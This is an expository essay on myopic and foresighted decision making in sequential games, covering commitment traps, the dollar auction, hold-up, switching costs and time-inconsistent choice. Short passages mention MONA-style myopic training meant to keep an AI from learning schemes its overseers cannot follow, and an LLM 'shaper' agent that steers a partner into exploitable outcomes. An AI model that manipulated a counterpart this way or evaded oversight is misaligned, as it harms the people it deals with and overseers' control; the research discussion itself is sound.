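# Myopia and lookahead in multi-step strategic decisions by artificial agents

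## What it means for an agent to be short-sighted in a sequential game

In a sequential game, players move one after another, and what a player can gain later depends on what everyone did earlier. Examples include chess, a wage negotiation, and a firm's dealings with a supplier over several years. A lone decision maker who faces a series of linked choices is a limiting case. An agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) is *myopic* if its choice ignores some later consequences of its action, for whatever reason. This often does little harm. It is harmful when each step looks worth taking but the steps together lead to a position where the agent faces a large loss and would also lose a lot by leaving. Artificial agents are well suited to studying this problem because nearly all of them have some limit on how far ahead they compute.

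### Game trees and limited search

Game theorists draw a sequential game as a *game tree*. The root is the opening position, each branch is a move, and each path ends where the game is over. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Payoffs may arrive only at the end, as in chess, or build up along the way, as in most business relationships. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012) call the first case the leaf model and the second the path model in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*.

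If the tree is finite and every player can observe every move, *backward induction* solves the game. It starts at the last decisions, works out what the player moving there would choose, replaces each decision with the resulting payoff, and repeats this one move earlier until it reaches the root. This requires the whole tree, which nobody has for chess. A chess program therefore searches to some *lookahead depth*, the number of future moves it examines before choosing, and uses a number called the *leaf evaluation* to stand for everything after that. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that this substitution can work because backward induction uses only the values of later positions, so an agent that had the exact values at the edge of its search would lose nothing by stopping there. In practice the values are estimates. In the model from *Computing rational decisions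 in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2015), for instance, a player samples some random continuations to the end of the game and averages them.

A short-sighted agent usually carries out only the first move of its plan, observes the result, and plans again to the same depth from the new position. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the engineering term for this scheme, *receding horizon* control. The plan can change along the way because the agent sees deeper into the game tree from each new position. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore distinguish hypothetical play (what the agent expects to do later) from actual play (what it does when it gets there).

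The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a payoff for each step of delay, so a payoff of 10 due in two steps counts as 10γ². When γ is near 0, only the present matters, and when γ = 1, delay makes no difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to discount, which is that an endless stream of bounded rewards then has a finite sum. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions a philosophical argument that an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step, and cares about nothing after its death, should weigh the future this way.

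### The supplier contract

In an invented example, a supplier offers an agent a contract that runs over six rounds, numbered 0 to 5. In each round the agent either accepts or leaves for good. Accepting pays it 1 in each of rounds 0 to 4, but accepting in round 5 costs it 14 and ends the contract. Leaving costs 3 for every round it has already accepted, so leaving is free in round 0, costs 3 in round 1, and costs 15 in round 5. All payments are between the two parties, so whatever the agent loses the supplier gains.

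Backward induction solves the game. In round 5 the agent would rather pay 14 than 15, so it pays. In round 4, accepting brings 1 and then the charge, for a total of −13, while leaving costs 12, so the agent leaves. In round 3, accepting brings 1 and then the exit in round 4, for a total of −11, while leaving costs 9, so it leaves. It also leaves in rounds 2 and 1, by the same reasoning. In round 0, accepting yields 1 − 3 = −2 and refusing yields 0, so the agent refuses.

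An agent might add up the payoffs of the next k rounds, count everything after them as zero, and replan each round. With k = 1, it compares a gain of 1 with an exit cost of zero or more, accepts five times, and in round 5 must choose between a charge of 14 for staying and a cost of 15 for leaving. With k = 2, it accepts until round 4, when it first takes the charge into account. Staying would now bring 1 − 14 = −13, and leaving costs 12, so it leaves. With a larger k, the agent takes the charge into account earlier.

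| Lookahead depth k | Round in which the agent leaves | Payments received | Exit cost or charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 5 | 14 | −9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only an agent that sees the whole contract avoids a loss. An agent with lookahead depth k = 5 misses a single round and still loses 2, because it has already paid to enter by the time it can see the charge.

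This result depends heavily on the assumption that everything beyond the window counts as zero. Suppose the k = 1 agent instead evaluated the edge of its window as Turrini's players do, by sampling continuations. Every continuation from round 1 adds between −3 and −11, so any average of them outweighs the initial gain of 1, and the agent refuses in round 0. A decent leaf evaluation can thus replace five rounds of search, but only if the agent's simulations include the exit terms, which requires the agent to be rather well informed already.

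The table also does not show that seeing further ahead is always better. Liu (2016), in *Preference at First Sight*, gives a two-stage counterexample. Alice chooses left or right twice, and ranks the outcomes right-right, left-left, right-left, left-right, from best to worst. If at the start she sees only left-right and right-left, she goes right, and then discovers right-right. If she also sees left-left, she goes left and gets only her second choice. In the supplier contract, the totals rise with every step of depth because all the unfavorable consequences come at the end.

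### Four sources of myopia

An agent can sign the supplier contract for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

An agent that sees all six rounds can still accept the contract if it discounts future payoffs heavily. With discount factor γ, it values the whole contract at 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ − 14γ⁵, which is positive for every γ below about 0.73. At that threshold, the charge five steps away is discounted to about a fifth of its size, or 2.9, which is also the discounted value of the five payments. An agent with a lower γ accepts, stays to the end and finishes with an undiscounted total of −9, as it expected. Once in the contract, an agent leaves only if its γ is above a threshold that rises with the exit cost, from roughly 0.81 in round 1 to 0.93 in round 4. An agent with γ = 0.75 would therefore refuse the contract at the outset, but if someone signed it up for round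 0, it would then stay and pay the 14.

An agent's choices do not always shift gradually toward later rewards as its discount factor γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Very impatient and very patient agents therefore take the 10, while a moderately patient agent takes the second branch because it values the 50 but discounts much of the loss that follows. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports an abrupt switch in an experiment where the agent chose between a small instant reward and a larger delayed one. For γ up to 0.4, the agent took the instant reward every time and collected 792 in total. At 0.5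 it wavered between the two policies, and at 0.6 and above it collected the optimal 33,000.

*Shallow search.* This is the agent of the table. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, who simulated several kinds of biased decision maker, keep it formally apart from the discounter: one agent has a lowered γ, the other weighs all payoffs within h steps properly and gives zero weight to the rest. In the supplier contract the two behave differently enough for an observer to tell them apart. The discounter either refuses or stays to the end, whereas an agent with a depth between 2 and 5 signs, discovers the charge, and walks out at a loss. (Plans that shift as the horizon moves are a subject of their own, and so is the horizon effect, a related fault in game-playing programs.)

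Deeper search is the obvious remedy for short-sightedness, and it works when limited depth is the cause. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests planners that use a learned model to imagine the results of candidate actions and score each candidate by how close it comes to a target. When the window is five steps and the target is twenty steps away, no imagined sequence can reach the target, and the scores are a poor guide to which actions are good. Training the model on longer sequences did not extend the useful range beyond ten steps, but lengthening the window to match the distance extended it to at least the twenty steps tested.

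However, for any fixed lookahead depth, there is a contract that defeats it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every horizon there is a task that needs a larger one. Suppose the supplier moves its charge from round 5 to round 20 and raises it to 59, just under the exit cost of 60, but keeps the other terms the same. An agent with k = 6, which was safe under the original contract, now leaves in round 15 with a loss of 30.

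The most short-sighted agent takes whichever step scores best by itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents built on language models tend to work this way when they reason step by step. They call an action a "myopic trap" if it scores best at its own step but leads somewhere worse. For any scoring rule that ranks one action above another in some position, and any number M, they prove that there is an environment in which an agent that follows the scores receives 0 and a better policy would have received at least M, so the loss has no upper bound. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often such environments occur. They also prove that a single step of true lookahead is enough in some environments where every agent that follows the scores fails. It is not enough in the supplier contract, where the k = 1 agent reads the true payoff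 of its next step and still ends with −9.

An agent that searches deeply and does not discount future payoffs can still be short-sighted if its model assumes the other party does not react. Suppose it has the exit terms right but assumes the supplier's behaviour is fixed. Accepting has paid 1 so far, so it expects accepting to pay 1 in round 5 too. It expects a total of 6, signs, and later pays the 14. Searching deeper only makes it more confident, because it counts income from further rounds that it will not receive.

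Agents that do model a response can show milder forms of the same fault. Mirrokni and colleagues point out that a player who searches two moves deep has to model the opponent's reply as if the opponent searched only one move deep, because anything further is beyond the player's own search. An opponent who also searches two moves deep sees further than this model assumes. In Turrini's framework, a player can hold explicit beliefs about how far the others can see, and can exploit an opponent it believes to be short-sighted if that belief is correct.

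Learning agents can also be short-sighted. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When each learner treated the other as part of its environment, the pair ended in mutual defection. The experimenters then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which updated its own policy only after observing several of the other's updates. The shaper steered its partner into outcomes that the shaper could exploit.

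Measuring how much a counterpart gains from an agent's failure to anticipate it requires a benchmark for what the counterpart could have gained from an agent that did anticipate it. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy x to which the other player then responds optimally. This is the maximum over x of u(x, b(x)), where u is the committing player's payoff and b(x) is the other player's best response. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) follows the common convention that the responder breaks ties in the committing player's favour, and *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) stresses that x may be a random mixture of moves.

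The value for the supplier is 0. The agent can always refuse, and money only changes hands, so the supplier can earn nothing from an agent that responds optimally. The 9 it takes from a myopic agent therefore comes entirely from the agent's myopia. A theorem in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) gives a similar example, a game whose Stackelberg value is 0 but in which a player can earn about 1 per round against a common type of learning algorithm that favours whatever has performed best so far.

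*A training objective that rewards only the near term.* The last source of short-sightedness is the agent's training, so the finished system may have no search depth or discount setting that reveals it. A standard reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards) adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward of the current step plus the discounted rewards of later ones. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the later rewards to stop a system from learning elaborate schemes that its overseers cannot follow. They note that this is equivalent to γ = 0 or a horizon of one step. The short horizon often has no such purpose. Garcia Segura and colleagues observe that when developers apply the common methods for fine-tuning language models, they typically treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward.

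An agent trained on the supplier contract with each round's payoff as the only reward for that round's choice would learn to accept in rounds 0 to 4 and to pay in round 5. But I would be wary of inferring too much from the objective because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a myopically trained system can still behave coherently over long stretches. For example, a model trained to predict one word at a time can produce a sensible paragraph. Foresight can also enter through the reward. If an overseer who understood the contract subtracted 2 from the reward for the first acceptance, the agent would compare 1 − 2 for accepting with 0 for declining, and would decline without looking past round 0.

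### The parts of the trap

The supplier contract is a *commitment trap*, a sequential interaction in which each step looks worth taking but increases what the agent would lose by stopping. Its four parts are an early gain, a hidden or distant loss, a growing loss from exiting, and a counterpart who profits. Changing one part at a time shows what each contributes.

The early gain is the only reason to start. If the opening rounds gave the agent a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1, even the k = 1 agent would decline to play.

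Delaying the charge keeps it outside the lookahead window and gives the exit cost time to grow. A charge of 14 in round 0 would deter every agent in the table. A charge in round 1 would still catch the k = 1 agent, but the exit cost at that point is only 3, so the largest whole-number charge the supplier could demand is 2, and the agent would end with −1.

Of the four parts, the *exit cost* (what an agent must pay or forgo to leave at a given point) determines how much a short-sighted agent can lose. If leaving were free, the k = 1 agent would collect five payments, refuse the charge, and leave with 5, as would any agent that searches deeper. A flat exit fee of 3 would still leave it with 2. The agent loses money in the contract because the exit cost rises faster than the gains. With n rounds of gain g and an exit cost that grows by c per round, the supplier can charge anything just under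 nc. The agent's total is then just above n(g − c), which for the contract is just above −10. If c is no larger than g, the agent cannot lose money, however few steps it looks ahead.

Without a counterpart, whether the agent loses is a matter of luck. The late charge might be 2, in which case the k = 1 agent finishes with 3, or it might be 40, in which case the agent leaves and finishes with −10. The charge is no longer matched to the exit cost, so no one has a reason to pay out 5 in the early rounds. The counterpart need not have planned every move. In the dollar auction, where the two highest bidders both pay but only one wins the dollar, the bidders raise the cost of stopping for each other while the auctioneer collects the money.

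## Commitment traps in game theory

In a dollar auction, the bidders trap each other, and each could have foreseen the loss. The same is true of the other standard commitment traps in game theory. An agent that reasons backward from the end of the game avoids the loss. In some cases it gives up nothing by doing so, but in others it has to turn down a deal that could have left both parties better off.

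### The dollar auction

In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also pays and gets nothing. Bids rise in steps of five cents.

In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins the dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay their bids. Suppose Ann and Ben each look one bid ahead and assume the other will then stop. If Ann has bid 5 cents and Ben 10, she loses 5 cents by quitting but expects to gain 85 by bidding 15. Once Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben a dollar, quitting costs her 95 cents, while winning at $1.05 would cost her a net 5 cents, as Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains. In general, a bidder who has bid x cents and trails by 5 loses x by quitting and expects 100 − (x + 10) = 90 − x from raising. Raising looks 90 cents better at every price, so a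 bidder who reasons this way never sees a reason to stop. If each has $2.50, Ben ends up paying $2.50 and Ann $2.45, and the auctioneer collects $4.95 for a dollar.

In real dollar auctions, people often bid more than the prize is worth. Shubik, whose colleagues played the game at parties, reported that total payments of three to five dollars for a one-dollar bill were not uncommon. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* describes a series of experiments with a small version of the auction, in which most people, including experienced managers, bid more than €10 for €10.

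O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that two rational bidders with limited money would behave quite differently. Let the stake be s and each player's bankroll be b, both counted in bid units. The first player should open with

((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division, and the other player should stay out. For a dollar in nickels, s = 20, and a bankroll of $2.50 makes b = 50. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, so the opening bid is 12 units, or 60 cents. Ann makes 40 cents and Ben loses nothing.

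Backward induction explains the opening bid of 12. A bid of 50 wins because nobody can top it. A bidder will add up to 19 units to win a prize of 20, but not 20 units, since O'Neill assumes that players do not bid when they would gain nothing. A player at 31 can therefore answer a challenge by jumping to 50. The opponent, who is below 31, cannot profitably reach 50, and a smaller raise would only provoke the jump, so the opponent gives up. This makes a bid of 31 as good as a bid of 50. By the same argument, 12 is as good as 31, and subtracting another 19 would go below zero. A lower opening bid fails because, for example, if Ann bids 1, Ben bids 12, and Ann would need 30 more units to reach the next safe point.

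The same reasoning applies to an auction that is already running. If Ann has bid 75 cents and Ben a dollar, Ann should jump to $1.55, because she pays 80 cents more and wins a dollar. If Ann has bid 50 cents and Ben 75, the same jump would cost her another $1.05, so she should quit. A bidder who looks only one bid ahead always raises by a nickel, which is a mistake in both cases.

The opening bid is very sensitive to the bankroll. With $2.85 each, Ann should open at 95 cents, but with $2.90 each, she should open at 5 cents. A player who finds the opening bid by search must also look further ahead as the bankroll grows. At $2.50, the search covers five bids (the opening, a challenge, the jump to $1.55, another challenge, and the jump to $2.50). At $250, it covers 527, although a player who knows the formula doesn't need to search.

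### What happens when O'Neill's assumptions fail

O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap". The proof, however, assumes that both players know the bankrolls, choose without randomizing, care only about their own profit, and make no deals or threats. Later authors relaxed these conditions one at a time.

Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed that rational players should not bid against each other when bids come in fixed units. In a more general model, he found equilibria with escalation, in which both sides bid firmly at first and then settle at a common level. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Later accounts differ on what he changed to get this result. Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, attribute the escalation to randomized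 strategies, whereas Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, describe a variant without a minimum raise, so that bidders can keep topping each other by ever smaller amounts as the price levels off. Waniek and colleagues also report Demange's 1992 result that if the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

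Shubik set no limit on the bidders' money, and without a limit backward induction has no last bid to start from. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) points out that both players never bidding is not an equilibrium of the unlimited game, because if Ben is sure never to bid, Ann should bid once and take the prize.

Ødegaard and Zheng solved the unlimited version. Let v be the value of the prize and δ the size of a raise. A bidder who trails by δ must add 2δ to take the lead. In one equilibrium, the trailing bidder raises with a probability y that leaves it indifferent between raising and quitting. Trailing is then worth 0, and leading is worth 2δ. The leader wins v if the other bidder quits and otherwise becomes the trailing bidder, so leading is also worth (1 − y)v. Therefore y = 1 − 2δ/v, which is 0.9 for a one-dollar prize and five-cent raises.

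In equilibrium the auctioneer never expects to collect more than the prize is worth, but a single auction can bring in much more. Once the bids stand at 5 and 10 cents, there is about a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the next 19 raises all occur and push the price past a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng also find equilibria in which the first nickel wins unopposed, and many in between. They suggest that bidding may escalate in experiments because bidders fail to coordinate on one of the cheap equilibria. This could explain an occasional expensive auction, but it fits Shubik's reports less well, because under the same strategy total payments reach three dollars only about 5% of the time. His evidence is anecdotal, but bidders who look one bid ahead seem the simpler explanation.

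Adding bidders to a dollar auction does not necessarily leave them worse off as a group. *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* describes three-player equilibria in which the player in third place keeps trying to catch up until the gap grows too wide. Once two leaders have emerged, the three players together keep more of the prize in these equilibria than they would if whoever fell to third place dropped out immediately.

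O'Neill's strategy does badly against an opponent who does not care about profit. Waniek and colleagues consider a malicious player, who wants only to make the other player lose as much as possible. Ann opens at 12, as O'Neill prescribes, and a malicious Ben bids 13. Ann jumps to 31, expecting him to give up, but he bids 50. Ann loses $1.55 and Ben loses $1.50. Ann searched to the end of the game without error, but she wrongly assumed that Ben wanted to make a profit.

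An agent that plays the auction many times might instead learn when to stop bidding. *Repeated Dollar Auctions* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and Michalak, 2016) uses a *no-regret learner* to choose the bidding strategy. This is an algorithm whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. After each auction, the learner can also work out what it would have earned by bidding the same way but quitting sooner. Its total shortfall against the best fixed strategy grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average shortfall goes to zero. This guarantee is of little use in the first few auctions, or in a trap that the agent meets only once.

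### The war of attrition

The biologist John Maynard Smith formulated a similar contest, the *war of attrition*, in which two players compete for a prize worth V and each chooses when to quit. Each loses 1 per unit of time until one quits, and the other then takes the prize.

In the symmetric equilibrium, both players quit at random times. Suppose Ben quits at rate λ, so he leaves during a short interval dt with probability λdt. If Ann stays for that interval, she loses dt and wins V with probability λdt, so her expected gain is (λV − 1)dt. She would never quit if λV were above 1 and would quit immediately if it were below 1, so she is willing to randomize only if λ = 1/V. By symmetry, she quits at the same rate. Her expected gain from the game is zero, because quitting at the start yields zero and she is indifferent between that and staying.

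With V = 10, each player quits at a rate of 0.1, and the contest lasts 5 units of time on average, so each player spends an average of 5 for an even chance of winning 10. With probability e⁻², or about 13.5%, the contest lasts longer than 10 units and both players spend more than the prize is worth. The contest resembles the dollar auction because Ødegaard and Zheng's bidders play nearly the same game in small steps.

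The war of attrition also has lopsided equilibria, in which one player never quits and the other leaves immediately. Amann and Leininger (1996) derive the game as a limiting case of a family of auctions in which all bidders pay, and use this to argue for selecting one of the equilibria.

An agent that never quits because it always expects its opponent to give up soon may do no worse as a result. If the opponent quits at rate 1/V, the agent waits for time V on average, pays V, and wins a prize worth V, so it breaks even, as it would with any other plan. If the opponent realizes that the agent will not quit, the agent wins at once. But two such agents will go on paying forever. Foresight removes this danger but cannot make the contest profitable, since two players who reason perfectly still expect to spend the full value of the prize between them. Tossing a coin for the prize would be better,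 worth V/2 to each on average, but the loser would have to keep the agreement.

### The hold-up problem

In the *hold-up problem*, one party makes an investment that is valuable mainly within one relationship, and the other party then bargains over the proceeds. Suppose a parts maker can spend 6 on tooling for one customer, and the tooling creates 10 of value for the two of them. They agree on a price only after the tooling exists. By then the 6 can't be recovered, and neither side gets anything more without a deal, so bargainers with equal power split the 10 evenly. The parts maker receives 5 and loses 1 overall, while the customer gains 5.

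A myopic agent invests because it compares the cost of 6 with the 10 the investment creates and ignores the bargaining. A foresighted agent expects to receive 5, so it refuses. It avoids a loss of 1, but a surplus of 10 − 6 = 4 is never created. In the supplier contract, refusing only deprived the supplier of a chance to profit at the agent's expense. Here the customer would gladly promise a better price, but the parts maker has no reason to believe it, because the customer will do best to bargain again once the tooling is in place.

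A binding contract solves the problem. If the two agree in advance on a price of 8, and a court will enforce it, the parts maker gains 8 − 6 = 2 and the customer gains 10 − 8 = 2. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. But the contract has to prevent the customer from reopening the bargaining. If the customer can refuse delivery without penalty, the parts maker again expects to be paid 5.

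An advance payment still leaves a need for enforcement, now to protect the customer. Suppose the customer pays 3 beforehand and the two still split the 10 afterward. A parts maker that invests ends with 3 − 6 + 5 = 2, but one that keeps the money and does nothing ends with 3.

Contracts are hardest to use where a court cannot verify what the parties promised, such as the quality of a design. Economists who study such incomplete contracts, such as Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in a 1986 article, ask instead who should own the assets, because an owner can take them elsewhere if bargaining fails. If the parts maker could earn 4 by using the tooling for another customer, the two would bargain over only the remaining 6. The parts maker would get 4 + 3 = 7, enough to justify the investment. It would break even at an outside value of 2. A party without a contract can therefore sometimes protect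 itself by choosing investments it can use elsewhere, although it may have to pass up the ones that would create the most value.

### Switching costs

A customer who has learned one company's software, or stored years of records in its format, has to spend time or money to switch. Paul Klemperer analyzed markets with such *switching costs* in the 1980s, and he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the subject in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). Companies in these markets often charge new customers a low price and raise it later.

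Suppose a service costs any seller 4 per period to provide and is worth 10 per period to the buyer. There are two periods, and changing sellers between them costs the buyer 3. In the second period, rivals offer the service at its cost of 4. The current seller can charge just under 7 and still keep the buyer, so each buyer signed up in the first period is worth 3 in later profit. If several sellers compete for the buyer at the start, they bid the first price down to 1. The buyer then pays 1 + 7 = 8 in total, which equals the cost of providing the service for both periods.

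In this case a myopic buyer does as well as a foresighted one, because the sellers look ahead and competition forces them to pass their later profit to the buyer in advance. The trap arises when competition for new customers is weaker. Suppose only one seller's product creates a switching cost, while the others charge 4 per period for a product the buyer can leave freely. The seller whose product creates the switching cost charges 3.90 at first and 7 later. A myopic buyer saves 0.10 in the first period but pays 10.90 overall instead of 8. A foresighted buyer compares the totals and chooses another seller, unless the first price is cut to 1.

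Real markets fall between these two cases. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition for new customers can adequately replace competition for existing ones, but that lock-in more often softens competition and favors incumbents. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the initial discount alone whether the deal is bad. The discount may offset all of the later markup or only a small part of it, so the buyer has to estimate the later price.

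A buyer's foresight can also hurt an honest seller. If the buyer must invest heavily to use the product and expects the seller to raise its price afterward, the buyer may refuse, just as the parts maker does. Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in 1988 that a monopolist can benefit from inviting a competitor into its market for this reason. The competitor prevents the monopolist from raising the price later, which reassures the buyer.

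### Binding oneself, and the trap in a threat

Farrell and Gallini's monopolist gains by giving up an option. Thomas Schelling had made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): a party to a conflict or negotiation can improve its position by ensuring that it cannot back down, or would lose a lot if it did. Having fewer options can help a player in a game because the other players respond to the options that remain, whereas a lone decision maker who chooses well never gains from having fewer.

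In the hold-up problem, for example, if the customer could commit to a price of 6, the parts maker would break even and, with ties broken in the customer's favor, would invest. The customer would keep 4, its Stackelberg value. If it cannot commit, it gets nothing from a foresighted parts maker. In the war of attrition, a player who visibly cannot quit wins 10 immediately instead of having an expected payoff of 0. In the dollar auction, where O'Neill had to rule out threats, a bidder bound to top every bid could win for 5 cents instead of 60.

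Commitment works only if the other side sees it in time and believes it. A known preference for harming others can have the same effect as a binding promise. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues study bidders who know how spiteful the other is. A bidder who puts at least as much weight on the opponent's loss as on its own profit will usually win the dollar with a bid of one unit, because a less spiteful opponent does best never to bid. If both are that spiteful, neither backs down, and with bankrolls of $2.50 their final bids are $2.50 and $1.50.

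Scott Sagan's 2000 article *The Commitment Trap* describes a related danger in American nuclear policy. The United States had hinted that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan argued that such threats might deter some attacks, but that if one happened anyway, a president would feel pressure to carry out the threat to protect the country's reputation. He uses "trap" to mean the threat itself, which makes restraint harder for the party that issues it.

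Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that without a threat the chance of an attack is 10%, and the chance of nuclear retaliation after an attack is also 10%. A threat halves the chance of an attack to 5% but raises the chance of retaliation after an attack to 50%. The overall chance of nuclear use therefore rises from 1% to 2.5%. The threat is worth making only if retaliation would add less than about 3.3 times the harm of the attack itself, since 0.05/0.015 ≈ 3.3. A leader who considers only the deterrent effect overlooks the increased risk of nuclear use.

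### Which traps foresight avoids

The table compares outcomes in the numerical cases. In the first column, the agent looks one step ahead, as does its opponent in the dollar auction and the war of attrition. For the switching-cost case, the table shows the buyer's gain when only one seller has lock-in.

| Trap | One step of foresight | Full foresight | Full foresight and an enforceable agreement |
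|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar auction, $2.50 each | −$2.45 and −$1.50 | $0.40 and 0 | $0.95 to share |
| War of attrition, V = 10 | loss without limit | 0 expected for each | 5 expected for each |
| Hold-up, parts maker | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Switching costs, buyer | 9.10 | 12 | 12 |

Foresight alone is enough to avoid a commitment trap when the agent can refuse at the start and refusing destroys nothing of value. The supplier contract meets both conditions. So does the overpriced offer from the seller with lock-in, because the buyer has a good alternative. The dollar auction nearly meets them, if the players are right about each other's bankrolls and motives.

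Agents need an enforceable commitment when the dangerous first step is also the first step of something worthwhile. Deeper search cannot recover the 4 that the parts maker and its customer lose, because the parts maker already predicts correctly that the customer would bargain the price down. A more foresighted parts maker is more reluctant to take part, so the customer would earn more with a myopic one. The parts maker needs a contract, an asset that it can use elsewhere, or some other change to what the customer can do later.

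## Delayed costs and plans that the agent later abandons

The parts maker turns down a good investment because it cannot rely on what its customer will do later. An agent can likewise be unable to rely on its own later choices. It is *time-inconsistent* if it will later choose to abandon the plan that looks best to it now, even though the game has not changed.

An agent with a constant discount factor γ does not have this problem. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by γ, however far away the payoff is, so the agent's ranking of two payoffs never changes as they get closer.

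*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* adds a special preference for the present. The agent values a stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every payoff after the current period. In period 0, the agent gives a payoff in period 2 δ times the weight of one in period 1. In period 1, it gives the later payoff only βδ times the weight of an immediate one, so it may abandon its earlier plan.

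### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose a borrower with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can receive 10 now and repay either 12 next period or 22 the period after. Today, the loan is worth 10 − 6 = 4 if the borrower repays 12, and 10 − 11 = −1 if it defers. Next period, however, repaying costs the full 12, while deferring costs half of 22, or 11, so the borrower defers.

A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow it. It takes the loan intending to repay 12, but repays 22 and ends up 12 poorer. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. It foresees the deferral and refuses the loan. Robert Strotz described the problem in 1956, and Peter Hammond analysed naive and sophisticated choice in the 1970s. Edward McClennen defended a third approach, *resolute* choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute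 agent carries out its plan because it adopted it, even if it would now prefer something else. It borrows 10 and repays 12, a plan worth 4 by its original preferences. Because it repays 2 more than it borrowed, the loan makes sense only if having the money early is worth the extra 2.

The sophisticated borrower would gain if the lender removed the option to defer, because it could then take the loan and trust itself to repay 12. Having fewer options helps here because the borrower's later self is in effect another player.

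It could also commit itself by leaving a deposit that it forfeits if it defers. Deferring looks cheaper by 1 when the time comes, so the deposit must be larger than 1. A borrower that thinks its β is 0.54 expects deferring to cost 11.88, and might think a deposit of 0.50 is enough. It would then defer anyway and lose 12.50 instead of 12. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that people with imperfect knowledge of their own inconsistency can be worse off with a commitment contract for this kind of reason, and presents evidence that they often choose the wrong contract.

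Time inconsistency can also trap an agent that sees all six rounds of the supplier contract. A naive agent with β = 0.3 and δ = 1 signs in round 0 because accepting once and leaving in round 1 is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.10. In round 1, leaving costs 3 immediately, while staying for one more round and leaving in round 2 is worth 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.80. The agent therefore postpones its exit, and does the same in rounds 2 and 3. By round 4, its best remaining plan is to pay the charge, and it finishes with −9. A sophisticated agent with the same β predicts that it would stay to the end, values the contract at 1 + 0.3 × (4 − 14) = −2, and refuses.

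### Contracts designed for customers who change their minds

A seller that predicts a customer's behaviour better than the customer does can profit from the difference. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, analysed this for two types of goods. Investment goods, such as gym visits, have immediate costs and delayed benefits, while leisure goods, such as purchases on credit, have immediate benefits and delayed costs. In their model, the seller charges a fixed fee plus a price per use, which it sets below its own cost per use for investment goods and above it for leisure goods.

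To see why, suppose a gym visit takes effort worth 6 and brings a health benefit of 10 one period later. The customer has β = 0.5, a visit costs the gym 2, and the membership fee is due on the day of the visit. On that day the customer values the benefit at 5, and so stays home unless the gym pays more than 1 per visit. A sophisticated customer foresees this. If the gym pays 1.10 per visit and charges a fee of 5, this customer joins, attends, and comes out 0.10 ahead. A naive customer expects to attend even for a smaller payment. If the gym offers 0.90 per visit and charges a fee of 4.80, this customer joins expecting to come out 0.10 ahead, but stays home and loses the 4.80.

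The cheap visits help the sophisticated customer keep to its plan and help the gym profit from the naive one. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, observe that the pricing pattern in DellaVigna and Malmendier's model therefore goes in the same direction however naive the customer is. We can't tell from a low price per visit which kind of customer the gym is targeting.

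In DellaVigna and Malmendier's model, the seller knows how naive its customer is. Eliaz and Spiegler found that a monopolist that does not know this can get customers to sort themselves by offering a choice of deals. In their example, a casino visitor initially wants to play a slot machine once and would pay $6. After one game, the visitor would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a choice between games at $6 each and a free first game with the option to buy ten more for $49.99. A naive visitor chooses the free game, expecting to stop there, but plays all eleven. A sophisticated visitor foresees this and chooses the $6 games, then stops after one because another is worth at most $5.

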